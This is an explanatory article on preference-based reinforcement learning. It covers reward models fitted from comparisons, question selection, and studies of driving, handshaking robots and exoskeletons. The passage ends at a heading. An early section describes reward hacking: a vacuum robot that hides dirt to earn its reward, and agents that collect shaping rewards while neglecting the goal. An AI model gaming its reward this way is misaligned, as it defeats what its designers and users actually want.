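# Applications of preference-based reinforcement learning in robotics and other tasks without a clear numeric reward

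## Why some tasks have no usable numeric reward, and how comparisons replace it

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error from a numeric score. Preference-based reinforcement learning is a branch of this field for tasks whose goal nobody can write down as a number. A person, or sometimes another program, picks the better of two examples of behaviour, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to fit many such choices. Researchers have applied it to robot arms, legged robots, driving, video games, drug dosing and the output of language models.

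For a robot arm that wipes a kitchen table, the *agent* is the program that controls the arm. The agent receives an observation (a camera image, the angles of the joints) and sends an action (a command to the motors) many times a second. Its *policy* is the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one attempt at the table, and a *clip* is a short piece of a trajectory, often one or two seconds long. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each action also receives a *reward*, a single number, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward over a trajectory. Many algorithms give later rewards less weight by multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

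In the usual formalism the reward comes from the environment, but in practice an engineer often has to write it. Sometimes the task has a natural quantity to use. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, mention passengers' waiting time for a program that controls lifts and distance covered for a robot that learns to walk. The table task has no such quantity. The engineer could add points for every patch that looks bare to the camera and subtract points for jerky motion, but would then have to decide how many points each is worth. With a *hand-written reward* like this, a small change in the relative values may produce a policy that behaves quite differently, as Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*.

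### What makes a reward hard to write

Some qualities exist only in how a person feels. Wirth and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Kupcsik and colleagues taught a robot arm to pass a bottle to someone who was sitting, walking or running. The handover had to be as comfortable as possible, so the arm's path and stiffness both had to change with the person's speed. Sensors can record the force on the bottle, but not how comfortable the handover feels to the person taking it.

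An engineer can measure how high a simulated robot jumps and how far it rotates in a backflip, but a reward formula built from height and rotation may score an ugly tumble as highly as a clean flip, because smoothness is a property of the whole movement. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human choices to train a simulated robot to backflip, and thought it unclear how anyone would write a reward for it.

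People can usually tell at a glance whether a table is clean, but a robot's reward has to be computed from what its sensors record. Wirth and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns its reward once all the dirt is gone but detects dirt only through a camera. It can also earn the reward by covering the dirt up. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for scoring highly on the reward without doing what the person wanted.

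Other tasks have outcomes that share no common scale. In a simulated cancer trial that Zhao and colleagues published in 2009, the patient's death carried a reward of −60, which Fürnkranz and colleagues cite as an example of an arbitrary number. An algorithm that maximises expected reward will treat a one-in-a-hundred risk of death as equal to 0.6 points on the tumour score, and it is doubtful that any doctor would accept that trade-off. Wirth and colleagues note that an infinite penalty for death would break the standard algorithms, so somebody has to pick a finite one. Robot football has a milder version of the problem, because a corner is better than a throw-in and worse than a goal, but nobody can say by how much.

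Even a clear test of success may not give a robot enough reward to learn from. A robot that earns a point only when the whole table is clean may never earn one. Engineers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping, but the agent can end up collecting these while neglecting the goal. Rewards are even harder to define for robot swarms. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) considered swarms whose target behaviour makes sense only for the group, which leaves the reward for any single robot undefined.

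### What a comparison asks of a person

The swarm also shows why comparisons help. An expert who cannot write a reward for it cannot demonstrate the behaviour either, since that would mean steering every robot at once. The same is true of a machine with many joints and a body unlike ours. But the expert can watch two runs and say which came closer to the desired behaviour. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli add in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* that the expert and the agent need no common language, because the expert only has to notice a difference between two physical performances.

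A pair of behaviours to be compared is called a *query*, the answer is a *label*, and whoever answers is the *labeller*. The pair may consist of two actions in the same situation, two situations, or two trajectories. Comparing actions is demanding because the labeller has to foresee where each action leads. Most methods use trajectories, which Wirth and colleagues consider the least demanding to compare because the labeller can see the outcome. However, trajectories make the algorithm's task harder, because one label covers a whole stretch of behaviour and the algorithm has to work out which moments led to it.

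A numeric score in principle carries more information than a comparison, because scores can be converted into comparisons but not the other way round. However, people may not be able to supply that extra information reliably. To give a clip 6 out of 10, a labeller needs a scale that stays consistent over hundreds of clips, including those seen before the agent could do anything well. In a comparison, the other clip serves as the reference point. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people in some domains and just as useful for learning. But Kupcsik and colleagues got better results on their handover task by mixing the two kinds of query, and Wirth and colleagues thought the question needed more experiments with human subjects.

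Demonstrations are the older alternative. An algorithm can imitate them directly or infer a reward that would explain them (inverse reinforcement learning). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists the drawbacks: several different rewards may explain the same demonstrations, someone must be able to produce good ones, the learner struggles to outperform its teacher, and people often don't act as they would want a machine to act. But a demonstration shows a good action for every moment, whereas a choice between two trajectories gives at most one bit of information. Where someone can give a decent demonstration, it seems sensible to start from it, and the survey describes comparisons as a way to refine behaviour that an agent first learned by imitation.

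A person who makes a correction changes the behaviour itself, for instance by moving one point of an arm's planned path. The person must be able to improve at least part of the behaviour, but this takes much less skill than giving a full demonstration. Corrections can also become comparisons. Wirth and colleagues describe a system by Jain and colleagues for planning arm movements, in which the user could either re-rank the robot's proposals or supply an improved one, which the program placed at the top of the ranking.

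The terms for these methods overlap. "Reinforcement learning from human feedback" is the later term and the usual one for language models. Kaufmann and colleagues use it for the broader family, which also includes learning from scores, corrections and plain-language comments, and reserve "preference-based" for learning from comparisons and rankings. They acknowledge that others define the terms differently.

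### From choices to a reward

Training on preference labels with ordinary reinforcement learning requires a *reward model*, a function that gives each step a number so that the totals agree with the choices. Fitting this model requires an assumption about how rewards lead to choices. The statisticians Bradley and Terry published the most common one in 1952.

Suppose that each clip has a positive strength, and that the chance of choosing clip A over clip B is A's share of the two strengths added together. Total rewards can be negative, so let the strength be the exponential of the clip's total reward R, which is always positive:

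P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(R(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The probability that A is preferred depends only on the difference between the totals. It is one half when the totals are equal and rises towards 1 along an S-shaped logistic curve as A's lead grows. The Elo system in chess similarly converts a difference in rating points into a chance of winning.

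The fit then looks for rewards under which the labeller's actual answers were likely. For each label it takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that answer, and it adds these up:

loss = − Σ [ μ(A) · log P(A over B) + μ(B) · log P(B over A) ]

This is the cross-entropy loss. When the labeller chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. For a tie, Christiano and colleagues set both to one half. They left out pairs of clips that the labeller could not compare.

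Suppose the current reward model gives clip A a total of 2.0 and clip B a total of 1.0. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that the labeller will choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.731. But people make mistakes even when one clip is far better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random, with both clips equally likely. The probability becomes 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708. The loss is −ln 0.708 = 0.345 if the labeller chooses A and −ln 0.292 = 1.231 if the labeller chooses B, and fitting the model to a choice of B would change the rewards more.

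The allowance for slips matters most when the two clips' scores are far apart. If clip A leads by 10 points and the labeller picks clip B, the loss without the allowance is about 10, so a single careless answer can outweigh dozens of sound ones. With the allowance, the loss is about 3 and barely changes as the gap widens, so the answer has almost no effect on the fit. If the labeller picked B deliberately, having seen something in it that the reward model missed, that information is lost too.

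Adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change the difference in total reward between two clips of equal length, so the preference labels can't determine where zero lies. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the fitted rewards to have an average of zero and a constant standard deviation before training the policy on them, which is harmless for most purposes.

A more serious problem is the assumption of a single scale. The Bradley-Terry model gives each clip one number, so any two clips have a definite difference, even if one patient lives with a large tumour and the other dies. The reward therefore still contains an exchange rate between tumour and death. Deriving that rate from many concrete choices is a real improvement over inventing it, but the model will produce a rate even where the labeller has none. To address this, Fürnkranz and colleagues built a framework in which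 two trajectories may remain incomparable. There, one policy beats another if, for any given trajectory, it is at least as likely to produce something as good or better. This leaves some policies unranked, and an algorithm still has to run one of them. Most later work accepts the single scale.

Not every method fits a reward. Wirth and colleagues distinguish algorithms that learn a reward-like score from those that learn to predict the preference between two actions and those that search for a policy directly. The practical advantage of a fitted score is that it can be used to evaluate new trajectories without asking the labeller again.

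### Testing on tasks that already have a reward

Preference-based reinforcement learning is meant for tasks without a numeric reward, but most experiments use tasks for which somebody has already written one. The researchers hide the reward from the agent and give it to a *simulated labeller*, a program that adds up the hidden reward of two behaviours and picks the one with the higher total. Its answers are free and consistent, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times. They also use the hidden reward to evaluate the trained agent. Christiano and colleagues reason that if a reward function generates the preferences, a good agent should score nearly as highly on that function as one trained on it directly. Without such a function, researchers can only show people the behaviour and ask whether it meets the goal. Christiano and colleagues note that this is the situation in which the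 method would be useful in practice.

An infallible labeller makes the test easier. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes a benchmark whose simulated labeller can make mistakes. The labeller chooses by the logistic rule, with the difference in reward multiplied by a factor β. For the two clips above, it picks the better one with probability 0.731 when β = 1, almost certainly when β = 10, and half the time when β = 0. It can also give more weight to the last steps of a clip, as a short-sighted person might, skip pairs in which too little happens, and flip its answer with some small probability. On this benchmark, two well-known neural-network methods did well only when the labeller made no errors, and their performance dropped significantly as its answers became noisier.

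Tests with a simulated labeller can therefore show whether an algorithm recovers a known goal from a given number of answers, and which of two algorithms needs fewer. They are much weaker evidence about how an algorithm will perform with people. When the program chooses by the logistic rule, its answers satisfy the reward model's assumption by construction. Its errors are independent, while a tired or confused person is likely to err repeatedly in the same direction. A hidden reward also requires a goal that can be written as a formula. In a cancer-dosing test in *APRIL*, the simulated expert adds tumour size to toxicity and prefers the smaller sum, which is the kind of arbitrary trade-off that comparisons were meant to avoid. Simulated results are not a reliable upper bound either. Christiano and colleagues report that on some tasks human labels led to better scores than the true reward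 did, and suggest that people may reward useful progress along the way.

### Small beginnings, 2011 to 2017

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the field to two independent papers from 2011. One was an early version of the work by Fürnkranz and colleagues, whose algorithm learned to rank the actions available in each situation. The other, *Preference-Based Policy Learning* by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, introduced a loop that later work has largely kept. The robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, the algorithm updates its estimate of what the expert values, and the robot uses that estimate to construct the next policy. Akrour and colleagues wanted to train robots without a simulator, so each demonstration took substantial resources.

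*APRIL* followed a year later with a better way of choosing what to demonstrate. It describes a trajectory by the share of time the robot spends in each of several typical sensor-and-motor states, and scores it with a weighted sum of those shares. The weights must score each preferred trajectory above its rival by a fixed margin, with a penalty for any shortfall. Because many sets of weights usually satisfy a handful of rankings, the algorithm demonstrates the trajectory that looks most promising across all of them, allowing for the chance that the expert will still prefer the previous best. A clustering algorithm builds these features from the robot's own data, although later authors, including Christiano and colleagues, describe them as hand-coded.

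Akrour and colleagues tested *APRIL* on the cancer problem and on the mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A program simulated the expert in both. After 15 rankings of whole trajectories, *APRIL* had caught up with inverse reinforcement learning, which had received a complete expert trajectory at the start and needed about seven rounds on the car and two on the cancer problem. Fifteen rankings provide only 15 bits of information, strikingly little to replace an expert demonstration, but the policies had just two inputs and one output, and the simulated expert's rankings were always consistent.

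Wilson and colleagues, also in 2012, objected to asking for judgements of whole trajectories. Their queries compared two short runs from the same starting point. The runs lasted only ten steps in most tasks and 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding, in a bicycle simulation. The shared start ensures that neither run has an easier situation, but it requires a simulator that can start from any point. A program again answered the queries. It tended to prefer the run that looked more like what a hidden target policy, which the researchers had designed by hand, would have done. Real goals seldom take the form of a target policy, and Christiano and colleagues later doubted whether the approach would work for complex tasks or with human labellers.

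Some work moved towards real machines and real people. For *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag ran their method both in simulation and on an e-puck, a small wheeled robot. *Programming by Feedback*, published by Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues in 2014, explicitly allowed for a user who is not fully competent to judge.

When Wirth and colleagues surveyed the field in 2017, the bottle handover was still an exception. Researchers had tested nearly all methods only on classic toy problems, such as balancing a pole or swinging up a pendulum, with preferences derived from known rewards. Papers that used the same toy problem often changed its noise or features, so their results were usually not comparable. Typical algorithms needed 5 to 40 preferences on these problems. By contrast, a chess program that learned from annotations in game databases used 2.12 million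 preferences and only 15 features to approach the performance of a near-optimal hand-written evaluation.

The most common reward model of the period was a weighted sum of features that an expert had chosen beforehand, so the labels only had to determine a few weights. Christiano and colleagues instead used a neural network that learned its own features, which required hundreds of labels or more. When engineers know which features matter and are unsure only how much each should count, the weighted sum still needs fewer labels.

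## Learning weights on known features: driving style and movement around people

A weighted-sum reward suits driving well because a car can measure its speed, its distance to other cars and its position in the lane, and much of the difference between a brisk driver and a cautious one shows up in those numbers. But an engineer can't know in advance how much each measurement should count for a particular passenger. Even rewards meant for everyone tend to be flawed. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight simple sanity checks to rewards from earlier reinforcement learning work on driving and found problems with nearly all of them.

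### How one answer narrows the weights

The engineer lists the features and writes code that computes each of them over a whole trajectory ξ. If Φ(ξ) stands for the resulting list of numbers, the reward is

R(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ) = ω₁Φ₁(ξ) + ω₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

and only the weights ω are unknown. The program keeps a *belief* about them, which is a probability distribution over all possible weights. It starts out broad and narrows with each answer.

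With two features, speed and the gap to the car ahead, both scaled so that zero is average, we can draw the weights ω as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Doubling both weights doesn't change which trajectory ranks higher, so we can fix the arrow's length at 1. An arrow pointing right means that the passenger cares only about going fast, and one pointing up means that they care only about a long gap. Arrows pointing left or down mean that they like slow driving or short gaps. Before the first question, every direction is equally likely.

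Now the passenger watches two clips. In clip A the car drives fast and close to the car ahead, with features (1, −1). In clip B it drives slowly and keeps a long gap, with features (−1, 1). A's reward minus B's is 2ω₁ − 2ω₂. If the passenger picks A and never makes mistakes, ω₁ must be larger than ω₂, which rules out half of the circle of arrows. A second pair might set fast driving with a long gap (1, 1) against slow driving with a short gap (−1, −1). If the passenger picks the fast clip again, the remaining arrows all lie within 45 degrees of pure speed. Ten correct answers, each halving the remaining range, would narrow the direction to about a third of a degree.

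Real passengers slip, so the program doesn't delete arrows outright. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who cares only about speed picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−2) = 0.88, and someone who cares only about the gap picks it with probability 0.12. Bayes' rule then gives

new belief in ω ∝ P(answer | ω) × old belief in ω

If the two kinds of passenger were equally likely beforehand, the speed lover is now about seven times as likely as the other, though later answers can still reverse that. With more features, the belief can't be drawn on a circle, and the program represents it with a random sample of weight vectors.

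A planner then searches for the steering and pedal commands that score highest under the current estimate, for instance the average of the sample. The studies below that choose questions this way assume that the starting position and the commands fully determine the trajectory, so the planner can score a manoeuvre without driving it. This is closer to route planning than to learning by trial and error. New weights take effect at once because there is no policy to retrain.

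### Choosing the next question

Ten answers are enough only if the questions are good. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) chooses them by *volume removal*. The Bayesian update multiplies the belief in each ω by a number no larger than 1, so the total probability drops before the program rescales it. The program calculates the expected drop for each candidate pair and shows the pair with the largest. This favours pairs for which both answers are equally likely under the current belief, like the pairs that halved the circle.

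The program also builds the clips itself, and they must obey the car's dynamics and take place among other moving vehicles. On a simulated driving task, Sadigh and colleagues found that this method converged on the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively or didn't synthesise them. They then ran a user study.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Asking Easy Questions* that volume removal gives the highest possible score to a pair of identical clips. Any passenger will pick either clip half the time, so the two answers are perfectly balanced, but we learn nothing from the answer. They argue that the method works in practice only because the search usually gets stuck on some other pair before it finds an identical one. Nearly identical clips are also a problem. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık,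 Losey and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car for which the passenger's preferred merging speed is known only to be somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. A question that splits this range in half asks whether 24.9 or 25.1 mph is better, but the speeds are too close for anyone to tell.

Their alternative is *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights:

gain = H(answer) − average over ω of H(answer | ω)

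H is entropy in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. H(answer) is high when the program can't predict what the person will choose. H(answer | ω) is the uncertainty that would remain even if the program had the person's exact weights, so it is high when the person finds the two clips hard to tell apart. A good pair is therefore one whose answer the program can't predict but the person can give without hesitation.

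In the driving example, if the belief is split evenly between the passenger who cares only about speed and the one who cares only about the gap, H(answer) is 1 bit for clips A and B. Either passenger picks the clip that suits them with probability 0.88, which leaves 0.53 bits of uncertainty, so the gain is 0.47 bits. If the difference between the clips shrinks to a tenth, the program still can't predict the answer better than chance, and volume removal gives the pair the same score as the original. But the question is now harder for the passengers. Each picks the better clip with probability 0.55, which leaves 0.99 bits of uncertainty, and the gain drops to 0.007 bits, less than a sixtieth of what it was.

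The calculation uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model that makes no allowance for careless mistakes. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only be as good as its model of the person.

Information gain can also determine when to stop asking questions. The designer assigns each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and the program stops once no remaining question has a gain larger than its penalty. The case for information gain depends on experiments. The 2019 work included a proof that choosing one question at a time by information gain comes close to the best possible sequence, but in the 2020 work, Bıyık and colleagues concluded that information gain offers no such guarantee, because it lacks a property that the proof needs when each question depends on earlier answers. They added that the existing guarantee for volume removal is little indication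 of how well the program learns.

### Simulated users, then real ones

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues first used 100 simulated users with randomly drawn weights on each of four simulated tasks: driving near another car, tossing objects into baskets, reaching among obstacles with a robot arm, and steering an abstract mathematical system. On all four, choosing questions by information gain recovered the weights from fewer answers, and the simulated users made fewer mistakes, especially on the early questions. Adding an "about equal" answer option reduced wrong answers further.

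These simulated users answered according to the formula that information gain assumes, so the tests with people are stronger evidence. Fifteen participants did the driving and tossing tasks in simulation, and 12 worked with a real Fetch robot, a wheeled base with an arm. Each answered 15 questions from each method in shuffled order, without knowing which method had produced each question. They rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three settings. At the end of the driving and tossing tasks, the researchers showed participants one trajectory planned from each set of learned weights, and they significantly preferred the one from information gain. The researchers did not run this final test on the Fetch because planning the trajectories took too much computation.

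Before the questions began, the researchers described the features in plain language and asked participants to rank them, so that their answers would be consistent. The participants therefore judged the clips with the engineer's list of features in mind, which a passenger in an ordinary car would not do.

*Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık's later overview of his own group's work, reports a tenfold improvement in data efficiency over methods such as volume removal. The user study can't confirm that figure because both methods used the same number of questions.

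Both methods have to solve an optimisation problem before every question, while the person waits. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), Bıyık and Sadigh proposed generating several questions at once. Taking the ten highest-scoring pairs tends to produce ten nearly identical questions, so the group later chose batches with a determinantal point process, a sampling method that rarely selects similar items together. According to Bıyık, learning with these batches still converged quickly on several simulated robot tasks, and the batches took far less time to generate. The drawback is that the program can't use the answer to one question when it chooses the next in the same batch.

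### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

These questions would be unnecessary if a car could simply copy its owner's driving. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people would want that, using 15 students in a driving simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen. Each participant drove a 9.6-mile course. In a later session, they rode as passengers through parts of it in four styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's and their own. The researchers disguised each participant's own driving by changing the scenery and smoothing out the wobbles. Participants rated each style on a seven-point scale instead of choosing between pairs.

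Overall, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Depending on the task, 80 to 93 per cent gave their top rating to the style they believed was most like theirs, but 46 to 67 per cent misidentified that style. The difference between preferred and own style was significant on only two of the four tasks, and on one, changing lanes around a slowing car, participants on average chose a more aggressive style than their own. The sample was small and young, and the simulator didn't move, which may have distorted how fast the rides felt.

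Still, the result is a good argument for comparisons, because a car that learned only from its owner's driving would probably be too aggressive for its owner's taste as a passenger. Bıyık and colleagues cite this finding in their 2020 work, which uses a few demonstrations to form a rough initial estimate of the reward and then refines it with comparisons. They prove that, when questions are chosen by information gain, this order yields at least as much information as asking the questions first. But the proof assumes that demonstrators roughly follow the reward the program is learning, and Basu and colleagues give reason to doubt that assumption for driving. An engineer can give the comparisons more influence by having the program treat demonstrations as noisier, but this helps less when the demonstrations are consistently too aggressive than when their errors are random.

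Basu and colleagues also found that the gap between people's own driving style and the one they preferred changed with the task. A single set of weights may therefore be wrong for some tasks, however many questions the passenger answers. Bıyık describes one way to address this, in which each scenario follows from the person's previous choice and the program learns how the weights change with the situation.

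### Personalised driving in 2025 and 2026

Some recent driving systems keep the weighted sum but get the weights differently. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and an instruction into driving commands. Thirty people each drove 20 scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator, and filled in a questionnaire about their background and habits. One network learned to match the questionnaires with the driving, and reinforcement learning then rewarded the car for acting as the chosen driver had.

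The system also responds to short-term instructions such as "I'm in a rush". The reward for these is a weighted sum of safety, efficiency and comfort. A language model, such as GPT-5, proposes the weights and thresholds for each instruction, and human experts revise them. The training does not involve comparing pairs of clips.

Wang and colleagues found that the car's aggressive and conservative driving differed much more when the weights depended on the instruction. With the weights fixed at 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, the car averaged 7.86 metres per second under aggressive instructions and 7.75 under conservative ones. With instruction-dependent weights, the averages were 7.72 and 6.18, and mean travel times were 27 and 47 seconds. The success rate was lower for the aggressive style, at 67.4 per cent compared with 71.6 per cent for the conservative style.

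For the longer-term habits, ten evaluators compared the car's driving with recordings of the driver it was meant to imitate. Average similarity ratings for four drivers, two of whom were not in the training data, ranged from 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10. A competing method scored between 3.5 and 6.2. These ratings are high, but they measure imitation, which the Basu study suggests is the wrong goal. A better test would have the drivers ride as passengers and ask which ride they preferred.

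The competing method, from a 2025 system by Surmann and colleagues, trains one policy to work under many weightings of speed and comfort, so the user can shift the balance during a drive. Such a policy seems well suited to preference comparisons, because a few answers could set the weights without retraining.

*Drive My Way* has run only in CARLA, and the driving experiments by Sadigh, Bıyık and Basu and their colleagues also used simulators. Wang and colleagues mention one system with field experiments, Talk2Drive (2024), in which GPT-4 turned passengers' spoken or written commands into driving decisions. People took over the controls less often, but only in simplified junction and parking situations with little other traffic. Talk2Drive also learned from commands rather than from choices between rides.

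### Ten handshakes with a four-legged robot

*Learning Human-Robot Handshaking Preferences for Quadruped Robots* (Chappuis, Bellegarda and Ijspeert, 2024) applied the same method to a real dog-shaped robot, the Unitree Go1, which sat on its hind legs and offered its right front foot. The three features were how far the foot moved up and down (1 to 10 cm), how often (1 to 3.5 times a second) and how stiffly the leg resisted the person's hand. Each of 25 participants compared ten pairs of three-second handshakes. The program drew the pairs at random from a set of 15, so the study tested the weighted-sum model, which a hip-exoskeleton study also uses, but not a method for choosing which pairs to show.

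Participants then tried the handshake that the program had worked out from their ten answers. Nineteen (76 per cent) were happy with it, five were neutral and one was displeased. A standard medium handshake might have pleased many of them too. They rated no other handshake on that scale, and the learned settings clustered near the middle of the allowed ranges. The average movement, for example, was 4.9 cm, with a standard deviation of only 1.2 cm.

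In a second, more informative test, Chappuis and colleagues took the handshake the program had found for each participant and changed one setting at a time, by 2 cm, half a shake per second or a comparable step in stiffness. Participants preferred the original to the altered version in 71.5 per cent of trials, where chance would give 50. So the program had captured something about each person's preferences, or at least about people's preferences in general.

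When one handshake in a pair was passive, meaning the foot stayed still unless the person moved it, participants chose the passive one 58 per cent of the time. Many people apparently wanted to lead. None of the three features directly measures whether the person leads, though low stiffness comes close.

### What the feature list leaves out

A program that learns how a hospital delivery robot should drive might have only two features, the robot's speed and its distance from people. A patient who minds neither but hates being approached from behind will reject every clip in which the robot does that. The program can fit her answers only with weights on speed and distance. If the robot happened to drive faster in those clips, the program will learn a penalty on speed, and the robot will slow down but still approach her from behind. If the direction of approach is unrelated to speed and distance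 in the clips, her answers will look like noise. Asking her more questions would only increase the program's confidence in the wrong weights.

Choosing questions by information gain makes this problem worse. A question that would expose it asks people to compare two approaches at the same speed and distance, one from the front and one from behind. Because the features are identical, the model predicts a 50% chance of either answer whatever the weights are. The information gain is therefore zero, and the program would rank this question last.

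A milder problem is that a weighted sum treats either faster or slower as always better, depending on the sign of the weight on speed. If a passenger likes 65 mph and dislikes both 50 and 80, the sum can't represent that preference unless the engineer adds a feature such as distance from a preferred speed. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for an unknown function at every point. It can represent a preference that peaks at a middle value, and the program can still use the uncertainty to choose its questions.

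The usual reply to the missing-feature objection is that features can be learned too. A neural network can use the recorded trajectory and the person's answers to learn features to add to the engineer's list, and Bıyık reports that his group has extended its question-choosing methods to neural-network rewards. This could work for the hospital robot, since the recording includes the direction of approach even though nobody listed it as a feature. However, learning extra features takes more labels than fitting a weighted sum, and reward networks with no listed features need more still. Learned features are also much harder to inspect than a list of weights, where an engineer can notice that the weight on speed looks odd. Neither approach will find a preference about something the robot doesn't record, such as a patient's objection to its whine when it has no microphone.

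## Tuning a gait by comparing trials: exoskeletons and walking robots

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that moves the wearer's joints or helps to move them. The wearer feels straps that pull, jolts on landing and moments when a fall seems close, but no sensor combines these into a measure of comfort. Researchers instead learn which settings of the machine a person prefers, such as a step length of 12 or 16 cm. If long steps make the straps dig in, the wearer will reject long steps, and the program will learn to avoid them without any data about the straps.

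### Energy use as a substitute for comfort

Many researchers tune exoskeletons to reduce the energy the wearer burns, which they can estimate with a breathing mask. This doesn't work for Atalante, an exoskeleton that the company Wandercraft developed for people with impaired legs, because its 12 motors move the wearer's legs and the wearer doesn't have to make an effort. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) measured how much energy people used in Atalante and found that this didn't indicate which gaits they preferred.

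Energy use makes more sense as a target when the exoskeleton only assists, but it is still a rough guide. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 11 healthy people adjusted four timings of a hip exoskeleton while walking on a treadmill. They used 16.6 per cent less energy with their preferred timings than when they wore the exoskeleton with its assistance switched off. The saving didn't change significantly when the researchers shifted one timing at a time by up to 8 per cent of a stride. Yet preferred timings differed between people by as much as 22.5 per cent of a stride. Energy use would have given an algorithm little basis for choosing between nearby timings, although the study could have missed small effects because it had only 11 participants and a noisy measurement.

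Measuring energy is also slow, because the body takes time to respond to a new setting. Participants found their preferred timings in 10.9 minutes on average. Schäfer and colleagues say this is a quarter of the time an earlier energy-based study spent on only two settings, or half the time that study's algorithm took to settle.

### One setting per trial

For Atalante, engineers compute a *gait library* beforehand, a collection of complete walking patterns that are stable according to a mathematical model. The learning program picks one pattern, and an ordinary controller carries it out by sending the motors new commands many times a second. The wearer walks until they are ready to judge the pattern.

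Each trial therefore involves a single choice, which makes this a *dueling bandit* problem. A bandit is a slot machine with several arms that pay out at different, unknown rates. In the dueling version, the player only learns which of two arms did better. This is much simpler than learning a sequence of actions, because the program doesn't have to work out which moment of a walk the wearer disliked, or how one action affects what is possible later. But it can only choose among walks that the controller can already produce.

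In *POLAR*, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022) draw the same distinction between their own software toolbox, which looks for constant settings, and one by Bıyık and colleagues, which looks for whole trajectories. Exoskeleton researchers have mostly kept to the simpler problem of finding constant settings. According to the survey *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (2026), few studies have used preferences to optimise policies with many parameters. The main obstacle is that it is difficult to give a walking person two kinds of assistance to compare in exactly the same situation.

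### CoSpar: an estimate for every gait

The algorithm that Tucker and colleagues tested on Atalante in 2019 is called CoSpar. It assumes that each gait has an unknown value to the wearer and that similar gaits have similar values. It estimates these values with a Gaussian process, which assigns a correlation to every pair of gaits. For two step lengths a and b, the correlation is

k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2ℓ²)

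where ℓ determines how far the similarity extends. In the experiments with people, ℓ was 3 cm. Step lengths 1 cm apart then have a correlation of 0.95, those 3 cm apart have 0.61, and the shortest and longest steps in the library, 8 and 18 cm, have 0.004. If the wearer prefers 16 cm to 9 cm, the estimated value rises at 16 and almost as much at 15 and 17. It falls around 9 and barely changes halfway between the two.

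CoSpar treats the wearer's answers much as the Bradley-Terry model does, but uses a slightly different S-shaped curve, taken from the normal distribution. It then combines the answers with the initial correlations using Bayes' rule. The exact result has no simple formula, so CoSpar finds the most probable values and approximates the uncertainty around them with a normal distribution.

The program can choose the next gait by Thompson sampling. It draws one random curve from its belief and tries the step length at which that curve peaks. Each curve represents a version of the wearer's taste that is consistent with the answers so far. At first the curves differ widely, so the program tries many different step lengths. As the belief narrows, the peaks move closer together and the wearer spends more of the trials in gaits they like. Choosing gaits by information gain would provide more information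 about the whole range of step lengths, but the wearer would have to walk in more gaits they dislike. POLAR offers both methods, and its version of information gain leaves out gaits that the wearer would probably rate poorly.

Wearers had difficulty remembering more than two trials at once, so with CoSpar they say whether the current walk was better or worse than the one before. This also reduces the walking needed, because nearly every gait is used in two comparisons. Twenty trials can give 19 answers, whereas separate pairs would give ten.

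The wearer can also suggest a change, such as a slightly longer step. The program treats this as a comparison in which the wearer preferred the suggested gait, even though they haven't tried it. In simulations with 100 artificial preference functions, suggestions always improved learning, but these were based on the true function, so they pointed in a good direction. People's suggestions are less reliable. In *POLAR*, Tucker and colleagues give the example of a wearer who asks for a faster gait and then finds it uncomfortable, and they recommend treating suggestions as noisier than comparisons.

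Three able-bodied people tested CoSpar with 15 step lengths. After 20 trials each, they walked with the predicted best gait, the predicted worst and one in between, without knowing which was which. All three ranked the gaits in the predicted order, which had a 1 in 216 chance of happening if they had ranked them at random. One of them repeated the experiment with two settings at a time, first step length and duration, then step length and width, and the rankings again agreed with the predictions. But telling the best gait from the worst is an easy test, so these results are weak evidence that CoSpar can find the best among several good gaits.

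### Six settings at once

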